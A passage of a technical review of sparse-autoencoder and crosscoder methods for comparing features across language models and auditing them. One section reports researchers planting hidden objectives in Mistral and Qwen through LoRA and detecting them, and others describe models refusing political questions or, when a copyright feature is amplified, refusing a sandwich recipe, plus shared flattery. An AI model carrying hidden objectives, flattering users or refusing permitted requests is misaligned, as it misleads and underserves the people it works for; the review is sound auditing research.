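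Adding Qwen3.5 tests whether the method works on a different architecture. Three-quarters of its layers use linear attention, which moves information between tokens with less compute and is absent from the original models. When the researchers left out the training steps in which the new model selects features alone, its encoder worked well as long as the other models also helped select them. Alone, it reached only 0.43 of a separate SAE's explained variance, so those steps are needed to use the new model by itself.

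The instruction-tuned Llama is an easy case because its base version belongs to the panel. Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, is a harder one. Its score suggests that the dictionary isn't narrowly fitted to the original four models, but doesn't rule out features peculiar to Hunyuan. Both halves of the attachment are trained on Hunyuan's activations, so training could change what a rarely used feature represents, which would improve the reconstruction but make the old label wrong. Ognev and colleagues checked six labelled features in all three outside models and found that their strengths correlated with those in the original models at between 0.64 and 0.99. This suggests that the labels hold for those six, but the researchers had selected them for their clear meaning, and the dictionary has 32,768 features.

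Decoder-only attachment is less prone to this problem because it can rebuild only what the panel's activity predicts. It describes a new model less completely, but the part it fails to rebuild is more useful for finding differences.

### An atlas with a second dictionary for the remainder

Wu and Che built their auditing method on this idea. They use five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo-2. They train two atlases of 65,536 features each on these models, leaving Mistral out of Atlas A and Qwen out of Atlas B, so that each atlas has a test model that was not used to train it.

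Each atlas has the design of a crosscoder, with a single code $z$ computed from all four panel models together. The sparsity rule is BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest responses across a whole batch of positions, so that some positions can use more features than others. To attach a new model with activations $h_\star$, the researchers freeze the atlas and fit one linear decoder $D_\star$ by ridge regression. They then train a second, smaller SAE on the residual,

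$$r_\star=h_\star-D_\star z.$$

An auditor gets two lists. The first shows how much the new model uses each labelled atlas feature, measured by the length of the feature's direction in $D_\star$. The second contains the residual SAE's features, which have no labels yet.

The first list can be misleading. In Atlas A, a feature for phishing and other deceptive requests has a score of 0.13 in Qwen and between 0.46 and 0.74 in the other four models. The low score probably reflects Qwen's general scale in this atlas, because Qwen also scores only 0.14 on a feature for robots and futuristic technology. An auditor who looked only at the phishing score might conclude that Qwen lacks a safety feature.

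Attachment left 0.59 of the variance unexplained for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen. Since each of them belongs to the panel of the other atlas, their scores as panel members are also available:

| Model | Unexplained variance in the panel | Unexplained variance when left out | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.20 |

Qwen fits worse than Mistral, but leaving it out of the panel raised its unexplained variance no more than leaving out Mistral raised Mistral's. Much of Qwen's 0.73 unexplained variance was already present when it was in the panel. Qwen stands out more clearly in its behaviour. When it was left out, replacing its activations with the atlas's reconstruction changed its next-token predictions by 1.25 on the divergence measure, compared with about 0.18 when it was in the panel. Mistral's divergence when left out was 0.43, about the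 same as OLMo-2's as a panel member. Wu and Che take the Qwen result as a measure of how much of the model the panel doesn't cover.

### What a code from the panel cannot show

That interpretation is too strong, because leaving a model out changes two things. The atlas loses any features that only this model had, and the encoder no longer receives the model's activations. The code $z$ for a new model therefore depends only on four other models' activations on the text, whereas the code for a panel member depends partly on the activations it has to rebuild.

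Suppose the panel models have a refusal feature that is active on requests for weapons, and the new model has the same feature but also uses it to refuse requests for diet advice. On a question about diets, the panel's refusal feature is inactive, so $D_\star z$ contains no refusal and the new model's refusal ends up in the residual. An auditor might mistake it for a new feature, when it is a shared feature that is active on unusual inputs. Conversely, if the panel refuses and the new model does not, the decoder adds a refusal that the new model never made, and the residual subtracts it.

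In the SharedSAE comparison, Gemma fell 20 per cent short of a separate SAE when it had only its own decoder, and less than 2 per cent short when it also had its own encoder. Adding the encoder therefore removed most of the shortfall without adding any entries to the dictionary. These figures may not carry over directly, because a new encoder can repurpose features, and because Ognev and colleagues took the decoder-only code from one panel model at a time, whereas Wu and Che use all four together. Still, an unexplained share of 0.73 does not mean that 73 per cent of Qwen is foreign to the panel.

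Like the crosscoder, the atlas also has the practical drawback that an auditor has to run every panel model. An active feature describes the panel's response, so Wu and Che count it as evidence about the new model only if that model's decoder also uses the feature, if the feature follows the behaviour under investigation, or if it changes that behaviour when they intervene.

### Finding a planted objective

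Wu and Che tested the residual dictionary against a known answer by giving Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives. They used LoRA, which changes a model's behaviour by training a small set of added weights. One version was trained to promote an invented dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, another to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles, and a third to slip in advocacy for the Flying Spaghetti Monster.

For each altered model, they fitted a new decoder on neutral text, then trained a residual SAE on transcripts with and without the planted objective. They ranked the SAE's features by how much more active each was when the objective appeared. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each host. In the dessert version, passages that strongly activated the top features mentioned the brand by name.

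Two alternatives to the atlas method were tested on Mistral. An ordinary SAE trained on the altered model ranked the objective 12th on average, with a standard deviation of 6 across runs. A crosscoder trained on the altered model and Llama ranked it 9th, with a standard deviation of 5. Both needed 400 million tokens of training for each new model. Once the atlas existed, the atlas method needed about 53,000 aligned tokens to fit the decoder and 360 transcripts for the residual SAE.

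Wu and Che attribute the difference to the subtraction. They argue that once the atlas has accounted for common vocabulary and chat formatting, the planted objective has less competition for a place in the dictionary. This is plausible, but the methods also used different training data. In the one case with detailed counts, 59 per cent of the residual SAE's training positions came from transcripts about the planted objective, whereas the other method's 400 million training tokens must be almost entirely other text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same few hundred transcripts would show how much the subtraction contributes.

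Suppressing the six highest-ranked residual features while the model wrote its answer reduced the planted behaviour from 100 per cent of answers to zero, so the features evidently have something to do with the objective. However, the suppression had to be strong, which could make the answers generic. The auditor in this experiment also already had prompts that brought out the objective, and finding such prompts is often the hardest part of a real audit.

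In these experiments the Mistral decoder missed only 0.117 of the variance on neutral text, compared with 0.59 in the main test of attachment. Wu and Che do not explain the discrepancy, so the two figures should not be treated as comparable.

### Peculiar compared with whom

The residual depends on the panel as well as the new model. If a panel model has a feature, the atlas can include it, and little of that feature will remain in the residual of a new model that uses it in the same way. Removing that panel model may make the same feature look peculiar.

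Wu and Che found an example in the unaltered Qwen, whose residual on political prompts contained a cluster of features for emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that give less weight to individual rights. On their test prompts, Qwen declined to engage with any political question and framed every social issue in terms of law and order. Suppressing the cluster lowered the rate of refusal to 64 per cent and the rate of law-and-order framing to 42 per cent, while answers to 100 unrelated questions about subjects such as recipes and mathematics hardly changed.

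The four models in that panel all came from Western developers. The researchers caution that if the panel had included closer relatives of Qwen, the cluster might have become part of the atlas. Qwen's framing would then not be listed as peculiar, even though Qwen itself would be the same.

A fault that every panel model shares is harder to notice. Suppose all four models flatter their users, and so does the fifth. The atlas will include features for flattery, and the fifth model's decoder will use them about as much as the others do, so the residual will not show the fault. A fifth model that did not flatter its users would look unusual. Language models are quite likely to share faults, because developers train them on overlapping web text and sometimes on the output of one another's models.

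An atlas can therefore show that a model is unusual, but not that it is safe. Auditors looking for a particular fault must also search the shared features, where the labels may help them find it. Choosing a panel of carefully vetted models would also help. Wu and Che recommend treating any departure from such a panel as a reason for review, since behaviour outside the panel's coverage is not automatically unsafe.

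### Invented differences in crosscoders

Researchers can also look for model-specific features without a finished atlas, by comparing the lengths of each feature's two decoder directions in a crosscoder. For a base model and the chat model made from it, a common measure is

$$\Delta=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d^{\rm chat}\|-\|d^{\rm base}\|}{\max(\|d^{\rm chat}\|,\|d^{\rm base}\|)}\right).$$

This value is 0.5 if the feature's base and chat directions are equally long and 1 if the base direction has zero length. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) count features above 0.9 as chat-only and features between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. They identify two ways the original crosscoder's sparsity penalty can make a feature look chat-only when the base model also has it.

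The first is shrinkage. The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so a small but real contribution may not be worth its cost. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes a vector of length 4 to the chat model and one of length 1 to the base model, and the penalty is three times the length of each decoder direction. If the true length is $c$ and the decoder direction has length $n$, the loss is

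$$(c-n)^2+3n,$$

which is lowest at $n=c-1.5$, or at zero if that is negative. The chat direction shrinks to 2.5 and the base direction disappears. $\Delta$ is then 1, although the true lengths would give 0.875.

In the second case, which Minder and colleagues call decoupling, the crosscoder describes the same concept with different features in each model. The penalty counts each model's direction separately, so it is the same for one shared feature as for two equally strong features, one for each model, that are active on the same tokens. But limited space in the dictionary does favour sharing, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found, so a crosscoder can wrongly merge features that differ or wrongly separate features that are the same.

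To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and ask what multiple of it best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\rm base}=\arg\min_\beta\sum_t\big\|\beta f_t\,d^{\rm chat}-h^{\rm base}_t\big\|^2.$$

They do the same for the chat model and divide the first multiple by the second. In the shrinkage example, assuming the feature has the same direction in both models and nothing else is active, the multiples are 1/2.5 and 4/2.5. Their ratio is 0.25, which correctly shows the feature is a quarter as large in the base model. A truly chat-only feature would have a ratio near zero. To find the cause of a high ratio, they repeat the calculation on the crosscoder's reconstruction of the activations and on its errors. The feature has shrunk if it appears in the base model's errors, and other features are representing it if it appears in the reconstruction.

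They tried this on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In the original crosscoder, 3,176 features appeared chat-only, but most of them failed at least one of the two tests. A second crosscoder, trained with BatchTopK, had almost no such failures. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active and does not penalize the length of their directions. Small contributions can therefore survive, and describing one concept with two features uses two of the limited places. Fewer features appeared chat-only in this crosscoder, but more of them were specific to the chat model, including features for false information, personal questions to the model and several kinds of refusal.

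The test can place the chat model's direction directly in the base model's activations because the two models share a space. For models from different families, the same calculation would first need a map between their spaces.

### Reserving features for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken compare models from different families with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of the dictionary for each model. Of its 131,072 features, 5 per cent belong only to model A, 5 per cent only to model B, and the rest to both. Model A's reconstruction uses only A's reserved features and the shared ones, so errors in it never affect B's reserved features. Training therefore does not push the reserved features to become shared. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the most one-sided features keep some connection to both models. For the 500 features most specific to Llama, the Llama direction accounted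 for an average of 89 per cent of the combined length of the feature's directions in the two models.

In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one of two simulated models, the new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder. The advantage was largest when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept, as is probably usual with real models. The new design also produced more false alarms in most cases. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can check them, but has no way to check a feature missing from the list.

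For real models, they devised an exclusivity score. They fit a linear map between the two models' activations, independently of the crosscoder, and used it to translate a feature's direction from one model to the other. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a judge model compared the effects. A score of 5 meant the effects were completely different. The reserved features scored 5 more often than the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder.

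Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B yielded the clearest findings. One of Qwen's reserved features controls how closely the model follows the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Suppressing the feature led it to give a more truthful answer, while strengthening the feature led it to produce propaganda. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim that the country is superior. In tests with 30 prompts, each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other.

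In a second comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they suppressed it, the model tried to reproduce protected texts but mostly made them up. The researchers had expected the political features from earlier work, but the copyright feature was new to them. They also found a party-alignment feature in the other model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but that model is built on Qwen3, as its name indicates, so finding the feature there is not an independent replication.

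The broad party-alignment feature for Qwen appeared in all five versions of the Llama–Qwen crosscoder, which differed in their seed or in how many features they reserved. The American exceptionalism feature appeared in four versions, the Taiwan and Hong Kong features in two each, and the feature for the Falun Gong religious movement in one. A single run would have missed some of these features.

Most of the reserved features do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Both models' reserved sets included features for hacking, violence and sexual content, although both models refuse such requests in similar ways. Even features with a perfect exclusivity score of 5 can represent subjects that both models must have learned. Llama's include one for descriptions of hiking trails, and Qwen's include one for the web framework Django. Training tends to fill the roughly 6,550 places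 reserved for each model whether or not the models differ in that many ways, and 79 per cent of Llama's and 90 per cent of Qwen's were in use. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore claim only that the representation is exclusive, meaning that a direction has no linear counterpart in the other model. The other model may well represent the same concept in another form.

### Sorting a misfit

When a feature of a new model has no counterpart in the atlas, the cause may be a poor attachment, variation between SAE seeds, a gap in the panel's coverage or a real difference. No published study tests for all four. The tests below come from several studies and are listed with the less demanding ones first.

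1. **Poor attachment.** Compare the attached model's explained variance with that of a separate SAE trained for equally long. Then remove each panel model in turn, rebuild the atlas without it and attach it again. If these models fit as badly as the new one, the misfit is the normal price of being outside the panel. Otherwise, give the new model its own encoder, try neighbouring layers and check the token alignment. A feature that disappears from the remainder after these changes was an error of fitting. Use plenty of text as well. Ognev and colleagues classed 1,397 features as specific to one model on 20,000 positions. On 100,000 positions only 305 of them still were, while 497 turned out to be shared and 593 were too rare to classify.

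2. **Variation between SAE seeds.** Train the residual SAE again from several seeds and keep the features that recur. Then repeat the test with atlases trained from other seeds, because the counterpart may exist in the panel models and be missing only from this particular atlas. A feature found in one run out of five, like the one for Falun Gong, should stay off the list until more runs support it.

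3. **Missing coverage.** The panel models may have the feature even though the atlas lacks it, for instance because the training text contained no chat. Run them on the passages where the feature is most active, and fit a linear predictor of its strength from each panel model's activations. If the predictor works on new passages, the information is present in the panel and the atlas needs more suitable text or more features. If it fails, add close relatives of the new model to the panel. A feature that then moves into the shared part belongs to a family of models.

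4. **A real difference.** For whatever remains, check that the models behave differently without any intervention. Then suppress the feature in the new model and see whether the difference shrinks. Carry its direction into the panel models with an independently fitted map, and see whether it has the same effect there. If it does, they can at least respond to the same direction, and the difference may lie in when each model uses it.

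A feature can pass several of these checks and still be suspect. When Ognev and colleagues tested raw responses, 24 features responded in only one of their four models. Of these, 21 belonged to Gemma, whose activations are on a far larger scale than those of the other three. Gemma may really differ from the other models, but an effect of scale would produce the same pattern.

The political cluster in Qwen has passed only part of this procedure. Qwen fit the atlas poorly across three seeds, and suppressing the cluster changed the model's answers. But Wu and Che did not give Qwen its own encoder and do not report whether the cluster recurs in a second residual SAE or whether its direction has any effect in the panel models. Adding another Chinese-developed model to the panel would be an especially useful next test because it could show whether the cluster is peculiar to Qwen or common among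 models with a similar background.

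## Checking that registered features do the same work

Two features can point in similar directions, or fit the same description, and still affect a model's behaviour differently. An auditor who finds a harmful feature in one model may want to suppress its counterpart in another, so a registration needs tests of how matched features affect behaviour.

A feature's activity can be a poor guide to its function even within one model. In *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 start translating. They kept those active in four combinations of languages, one without English. This left 22 features in each model, by coincidence. They then doubled each feature's strength or set it to zero on 862 new examples, and scored the translations automatically.

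In Gemma 2, only one of the 22 features worked as expected in all four combinations. Doubling it raised the score by 2.3 to 5.2 points, and removing it lowered the score by 0.5 to 5.9 points. The effects of the other 21 were small or changed sign between combinations. One feature also stood out in Gemma 3, but less clearly, because several others had weaker effects in the expected direction.

### Four tests in order of strength

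| Test | What must agree | How a false pair can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Decoder directions, and preferably encoder rows | Features with the same decoder direction can be active on different inputs |
| Activation on held-out inputs | When and how strongly the features are active on new text | Two subjects may usually occur together |
| Transfer of labels | A description of one feature predicts the other's activity | A broad description can fit several neighbouring features |
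| Effect of removal | How the output changes when researchers remove each feature | The effects may agree only on the kind of input tested |

The geometry test is the easiest to run because it uses only the weights. The activation test should use text that wasn't used for matching, because matching picks the highest of thousands of correlations, which is partly high by chance. The order of the two middle tests is debatable because a description is coarser than a list of feature strengths, but label transfer directly tests whether people can reuse the atlas's labels.

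Removing a feature is the strongest test because it measures what the model does without that feature. A feature can pass the label test and still fail this one. In SharedSAE, feature descriptions carried over between models much better than feature effects did.

### Removing a feature and its match

Li ran the removal test on SAEs for the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Both models divide an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch through 12 layers. To remove a feature, Li subtracted its contribution from every vector at the SAE's layer, then ran the later layers on what remained. Li measured the effect as the change in all the model's output vectors.

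Li separately removes the feature's match in an SAE trained on the same layer from another seed. If $\delta$ is the effect of removing the original feature and $\delta'$ is the effect of removing its match, the output error is

$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2},$$

where both sums run over the test images. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the effects is at most half as large as the original effect. If removing the match has the same effect at half the size, the error is exactly 0.25. If the two effects are equally large, they must be within about 29 degrees of each other to pass. A match whose removal changes nothing has an error of 1.

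Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using 4,000 photographs. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and used Hungarian matching on decoder cosine similarities to find their partners in the other four. This gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. Li scored the pairs on 500 other photographs.

| Setting | Features per SAE | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 | Pairs that pass | Share that pass |
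|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 512 | 304 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% |

Every pair that passed the removal test had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7, but many pairs with such cosines failed, including about two in five at layer 6 of DINOv2. Counting matches by cosine alone, with a threshold similar to Paulo and Belrose's, would have given shares of 20, 52 and 79 per cent, which are 8 to 11 percentage points higher than the removal test gave.

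In Li's development setting, layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 features, 41 per cent of pairs passed. Halving the number of features raised the share to 70 per cent, while moving to layer 6 instead lowered it to 12 per cent. The SAEs at layer 6 were much denser than those in the other two test settings, with 552 features active per vector, so depth may not be the only cause of the low share.

Li chose the tolerance of 0.25, but the ranking of the settings doesn't depend on it. At layer 6, the share that passes is 7.5 per cent with a tolerance of 0.1 and 16.3 per cent with a tolerance of 0.5, so most of the failures there would still fail at twice Li's tolerance.

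Some failures might occur because the second SAE splits one feature into several. To test this, Li replaced the single match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's features, fitted to imitate the original feature. This raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345 at layer 6, and from 1,790 to 1,852 at layer 11 of DINOv2 with the smaller dictionary. Therefore, few of the failures are due to splitting that a fixed weighted sum can undo.

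### Predicting the result more cheaply

The removal test has to run the later layers for every feature, so Li looked for ways to predict its result with less compute. The cosine rule predicts a pass if the decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and the encoder cosine at least 0.71. The layer rule compares what the two features contribute at the SAE's own layer, before any later layer runs.

Suppose the features have strengths $z$ and $z'$ across all the vectors. Because decoder directions have length one, the squared difference between their contributions is $\|z\|^2+\|z'\|^2-2c\,(z\cdot z')$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine. Dividing by $\|z\|^2$ gives the layer error,

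$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine between the two lists of strengths, and $r=\|z'\|/\|z\|$ is the ratio of their overall sizes. The rule predicts a pass if the layer error is at most 0.25.

For example, take $c=0.95$, $\rho=0.90$ and $r=1$. The layer error is

$$1+1-2\times0.95\times0.90=0.29,$$

so the rule predicts a failure, although the directions are only 18 degrees apart. Rescaling the match would not help enough, because the error is lowest at $r=c\rho=0.855$, where it is still 0.27. If $\rho$ rose to 0.95 with $r=1$, the error would fall to 0.195 and the rule would predict a pass.

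The formula also shows that a decoder cosine of 0.7 is a lenient criterion. Two features with that cosine have a layer error of at least 0.51, even if they are active on the same inputs in fixed proportion.

The cosine rule wrongly predicted 57, 66 and 86 of the 2,560 pairs in each of the three settings, or 2.2 to 3.4 per cent. The layer rule was wrong on 34, 23 and 34, or 0.9 to 1.3 per cent. These low error rates are least informative at DINOv2 layer 6, where predicting that every pair fails would be wrong only 12 per cent of the time. The cosine rule missed 53 of the 304 pairs that passed there, about one in six.

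Li added the layer rule after scoring the comparisons planned in advance, and this timing could have favoured it. But the rule kept its advantage on a second sample of features and new photographs, making 32 to 38 wrong predictions per setting, compared with 58 to 63 for the cosine rule. It is also much faster than running the later layers, adding 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2 layer 6 instead of 1.08.

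The layer rule can still miss differences that grow in the later layers. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on a third set of photographs. Li therefore suggests screening pairs with the layer rule and running the full test where an edit's final effect matters.

Li's results compare different SAEs on the same host, and only for image models. They also do not show whether features that pass keep their meaning. Li tried to name features by the objects they respond to, but more than nine in ten did not clearly match any of the available object categories.

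### Controls for a registration

A good score means little unless deliberately bad registrations score much worse. One way to make a bad registration is to permute the matches, which keeps both trained dictionaries but gives each feature another feature's partner. If these pairs also pass, the test is too lenient, perhaps because removing almost any feature changes the output similarly. None of Li's 4,608 permuted pairs passed, while 640 of 1,536 correctly matched pairs of the same features did. A harder version would swap partners only between features for related subjects, since a random swap usually pairs features with little in common.

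Testing an SAE with random decoder directions shows whether success comes from the size of the dictionary or the flexibility of the encoder. Li froze the directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In each setting, none of the 3,200 pairs passed.

Several widely used SAE tests don't separate trained from random directions so well. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a classifier has to recognize a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the strength of a single feature. Accuracy was 0.70 with both trained and random directions. With so many features, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

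In another test, the researchers tried to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language. Random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.74 for trained ones. Directions that could move during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random start, matched or beat the fully trained SAE, reaching 0.78. Their descriptions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

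That partly random version also shows how a shared start can inflate the agreement between two SAEs. Suppose two SAEs start with the same directions, and after training each direction has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction. Even if they learned unrelated things, corresponding directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 with each other.

To test for matches that arise only from the overall shape of the activations, Li generated random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones and trained SAEs on them. These SAEs can learn the directions in which activations vary most, but nothing about particular images. None of the 2,560 pairs passed for SigLIP, and one passed for layer 11 of DINOv2. Li did not run this control at layer 6.

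SAEs trained on randomly initialized networks reveal agreement between features that comes from the input text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of similar size and trained SAEs on the results. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, feature descriptions scored about as well as those for the trained model. Scores were close to chance only when the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared.

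Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while later-layer features in the trained models responded to a wider range. Two random networks could therefore both have a feature for "1989" that is active at the same positions and has the same good label. Registering two such networks would show how much agreement comes from the text alone. It would also help to report results separately for features that respond to many different tokens, where this agreement should be weaker.

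Another control for removal tests is to remove directions taken from a separately initialized model. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses this control with models that learn one task in two languages. The main test removes the directions associated with the answer in one language while the model works in the other. If removing the separate model's directions does as much damage, the damage in the main test is not evidence that the model uses the same directions for both languages.

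### Decoding tasks across people

Brain researchers often test functional alignment by predicting what one person is doing from other people's data. In the 18-task test in *Integrating anatomical and functional landmarks for interparticipant alignment of imaging data*, for example, a classifier learns to recognize tasks such as moving the left hand or viewing faces from some people's maps, then identifies the tasks for people whose data were not used in training. Random guessing would be right one time in 18.

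The researchers prefer this to measuring how similar people's maps become, because similarity can rise for the wrong reason. Suppose a region has two voxels. For task A, the first person's response is (3, 1) and the second person's is (1, 3). For task B, the responses are swapped. The cosine similarity between the two people's responses to the same task is 0.6.

A bad alignment that averages the two voxels turns all four responses into (2, 2). The cosine rises to 1, but the tasks become indistinguishable, so a classifier can do no better than chance. The right alignment swaps the second person's voxels, which also gives a cosine of 1 but keeps the tasks distinct. The two alignments therefore differ in decoding accuracy but not in similarity.

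Some alignment methods reset every region's average activity to the same value, which removes information the decoding classifier could have used. The researchers therefore gave the classifier those averages separately to make the comparison with anatomical alignment fair.

The two measures can also disagree on real data. The researchers' combined method made responses to held-out film slightly more similar between people than a stronger registration that uses several kinds of brain image did, but it did not decode tasks significantly better. The similarity test had more data points, however, so it may just have been more sensitive to a small difference.

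### Decoding and removal across models

In an equivalent test for language models, researchers would fit the registration on ordinary text, train a classifier on several models' representations of labelled passages, and apply the classifier without retraining to a model that contributed no labelled data. Researchers have run this test on whole activation vectors.

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a common space from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 models, froze it, and attached OLMo-2 using unlabelled text. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, for each of nine properties, including refusal, toxicity and sentiment. They trained these probes only on the original four models and did not use the labelled passages for alignment. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing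 scores 0.5. The probes averaged 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo-2.

Several of these properties were so easy to detect that they didn't test the alignment closely. The probes for mathematics and sycophancy scored a perfect 1 in every model. Scores for the bias probe varied more, from 0.853 in OLMo-2 to at least 0.956 in the others. Kim and colleagues also chose their five models using a preliminary test of whether a linear map could link each candidate to Llama, and every model they rejected did very badly on it. Their result therefore doesn't extend to arbitrary pairs of models.

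Testing probes without registration shows how much the alignment contributes. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width, so a probe trained on one can run directly on the other. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), such probes averaged 0.48 on trivia questions, no better than guessing. Probes that used each activation's relation to 300 reference examples reached 0.94.

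The closest test of SAE features gives a more mixed result. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes that use only a few SAE features from Pythia 70M to Pythia 160M. The probes worked reasonably well on most of eight datasets, but not on those for programming code and language identification. Retraining the probes on the same features restored their accuracy, so the features still carried the information, but the original probes no longer extracted it correctly.

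Decoding shows that a classifier can read the information, but the model may not use it. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) tested whether models use it, with language models trained separately on different languages. The researchers fitted a rotation on translated sentences, then used it to insert the English model's activation for one country into the German model while it was answering about another. The German model's answer changed to the inserted country's capital in 85 per cent of cases. This happened in 98 per cent of cases with the German model's own activation for that country, and in about 50 per cent with random vectors. The rotation therefore preserves information that the German model can use, but this test moves whole activations, so it can't show whether individual features match.

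A rotation moves encoder rows and decoder directions in the same way, but other linear maps do not, so testing a single feature across hosts can require mapping the two differently. Suppose host B's activations are host A's with the first coordinate doubled. A decoder direction (1, 1) in A becomes (2, 1) in B, while an encoder row (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to give the same response. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses the corresponding rule for probes and tests separately how well probes and steering directions transfer.

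If both parts are mapped correctly, researchers could remove a feature from one model and its counterpart from the other, then compare how the models' predictions change on the same text. If the models use different tokenizers, researchers could compare only the predictions for next words or word fragments that both models can produce. Repeating the test with randomly shuffled matches would show how much agreement to expect by chance, and comparing two SAEs trained on the same model would give the usual baseline.

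No published study appears to have run this removal test on matched SAE features in different language models. Ognev and colleagues come closest, but they added features at four times their usual strong activation and compared which tokens the features promoted. Their method tests what a feature can make a model produce, which may differ from what the model normally uses it for. Variation between SAE seeds would also lower the score, since only 12 to 70 per cent of Li's pairs passed even on a single host model.

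## What a good registration would show about universality

Suppose a registration matched most of the features of several language models, and matched features had the same effects when researchers removed them. That would be evidence for universality, but the word covers at least four different claims:

- Models have the same individual features. Each direction in one model has a single counterpart in another that is active on the same text.
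- Models have the same subspaces. A group of features in one model spans the same part of activation space as a group in the other, though the individual directions may differ.
- Models have the same overall geometry. Texts that lie close together in one model lie close together in the other.
- Matched features have the same causal role. Removing them changes both models' outputs in the same way.

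Suppose two models represent the weather in the same plane, with warmth on one axis and wetness on the other. One model's SAE has four features along the axes: hot (1, 0), cold (−1, 0), wet (0, 1) and dry (0, −1). The other model's SAE has four features along the diagonals: muggy (0.71, 0.71), scorching (0.71, −0.71), clammy (−0.71, 0.71) and crisp (−0.71, −0.71). Both SAEs reconstruct a day at (3, 1) exactly, the first with the code "hot 3, wet 1" and the second with "muggy 2.83, scorching 1.41".

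The two models share the subspace and the distances between days, but none of the features. Models can also share a subspace without sharing distances. If one model multiplied wetness by ten, the plane would stay the same but the distances would change. Causal roles can differ as well. Removing "muggy" from the day at (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), which is mildly hot and dry, and no single removal in the other dictionary does this. Removing all four features would have the same effect in both models, provided their later layers use the weather in the same way. If one model uses wetness to recommend an umbrella and the other does not use it, even identical features would have different causal roles.

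### From registration to shared features

To conclude from a good registration that different networks learn the same individual features, one needs five premises:

1. Matched features agree more than chance would produce.
2. The registration method did not create the agreement.
3. The agreement reflects what the models learned, beyond the text they are reading.
4. The models learned it independently.
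5. The matched features are typical of all features.

Chance can produce high similarity scores. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give two reasons. The first is the models' width. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, has a maximum of 1. For unrelated random vectors of width 4,096 and a sample of 1,024 texts, its expected value works out at about 0.8, and it approaches zero only when the sample is much larger than the width. The second is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best score, which favours deep models because they have more pairs of layers.

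Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling which text goes with which activation in one model, repeating the whole analysis, including the search, and measuring how far the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. Feature matching needs this check even more, because each feature has thousands of possible partners. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) applied it to SAE features from 24 text, image and multimodal models. The best one-to-one matchings scored thousands of standard deviations above the shuffled ones. That rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the agreement is strong, because shuffled scores vary so little that even a slight resemblance would stand out.

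When training rewards agreement, as SharedSAE's does, shuffling the test data cannot remove the effect of that reward. A modest match between separately trained SAEs can therefore be better evidence for universality than a close match within a shared dictionary.

The shuffle also doesn't test the third premise. It breaks the link between activations and text, so any two networks that respond to the same words will score higher than the shuffled baseline. The better control is a pair of hosts with random weights, like those Heap and colleagues studied.

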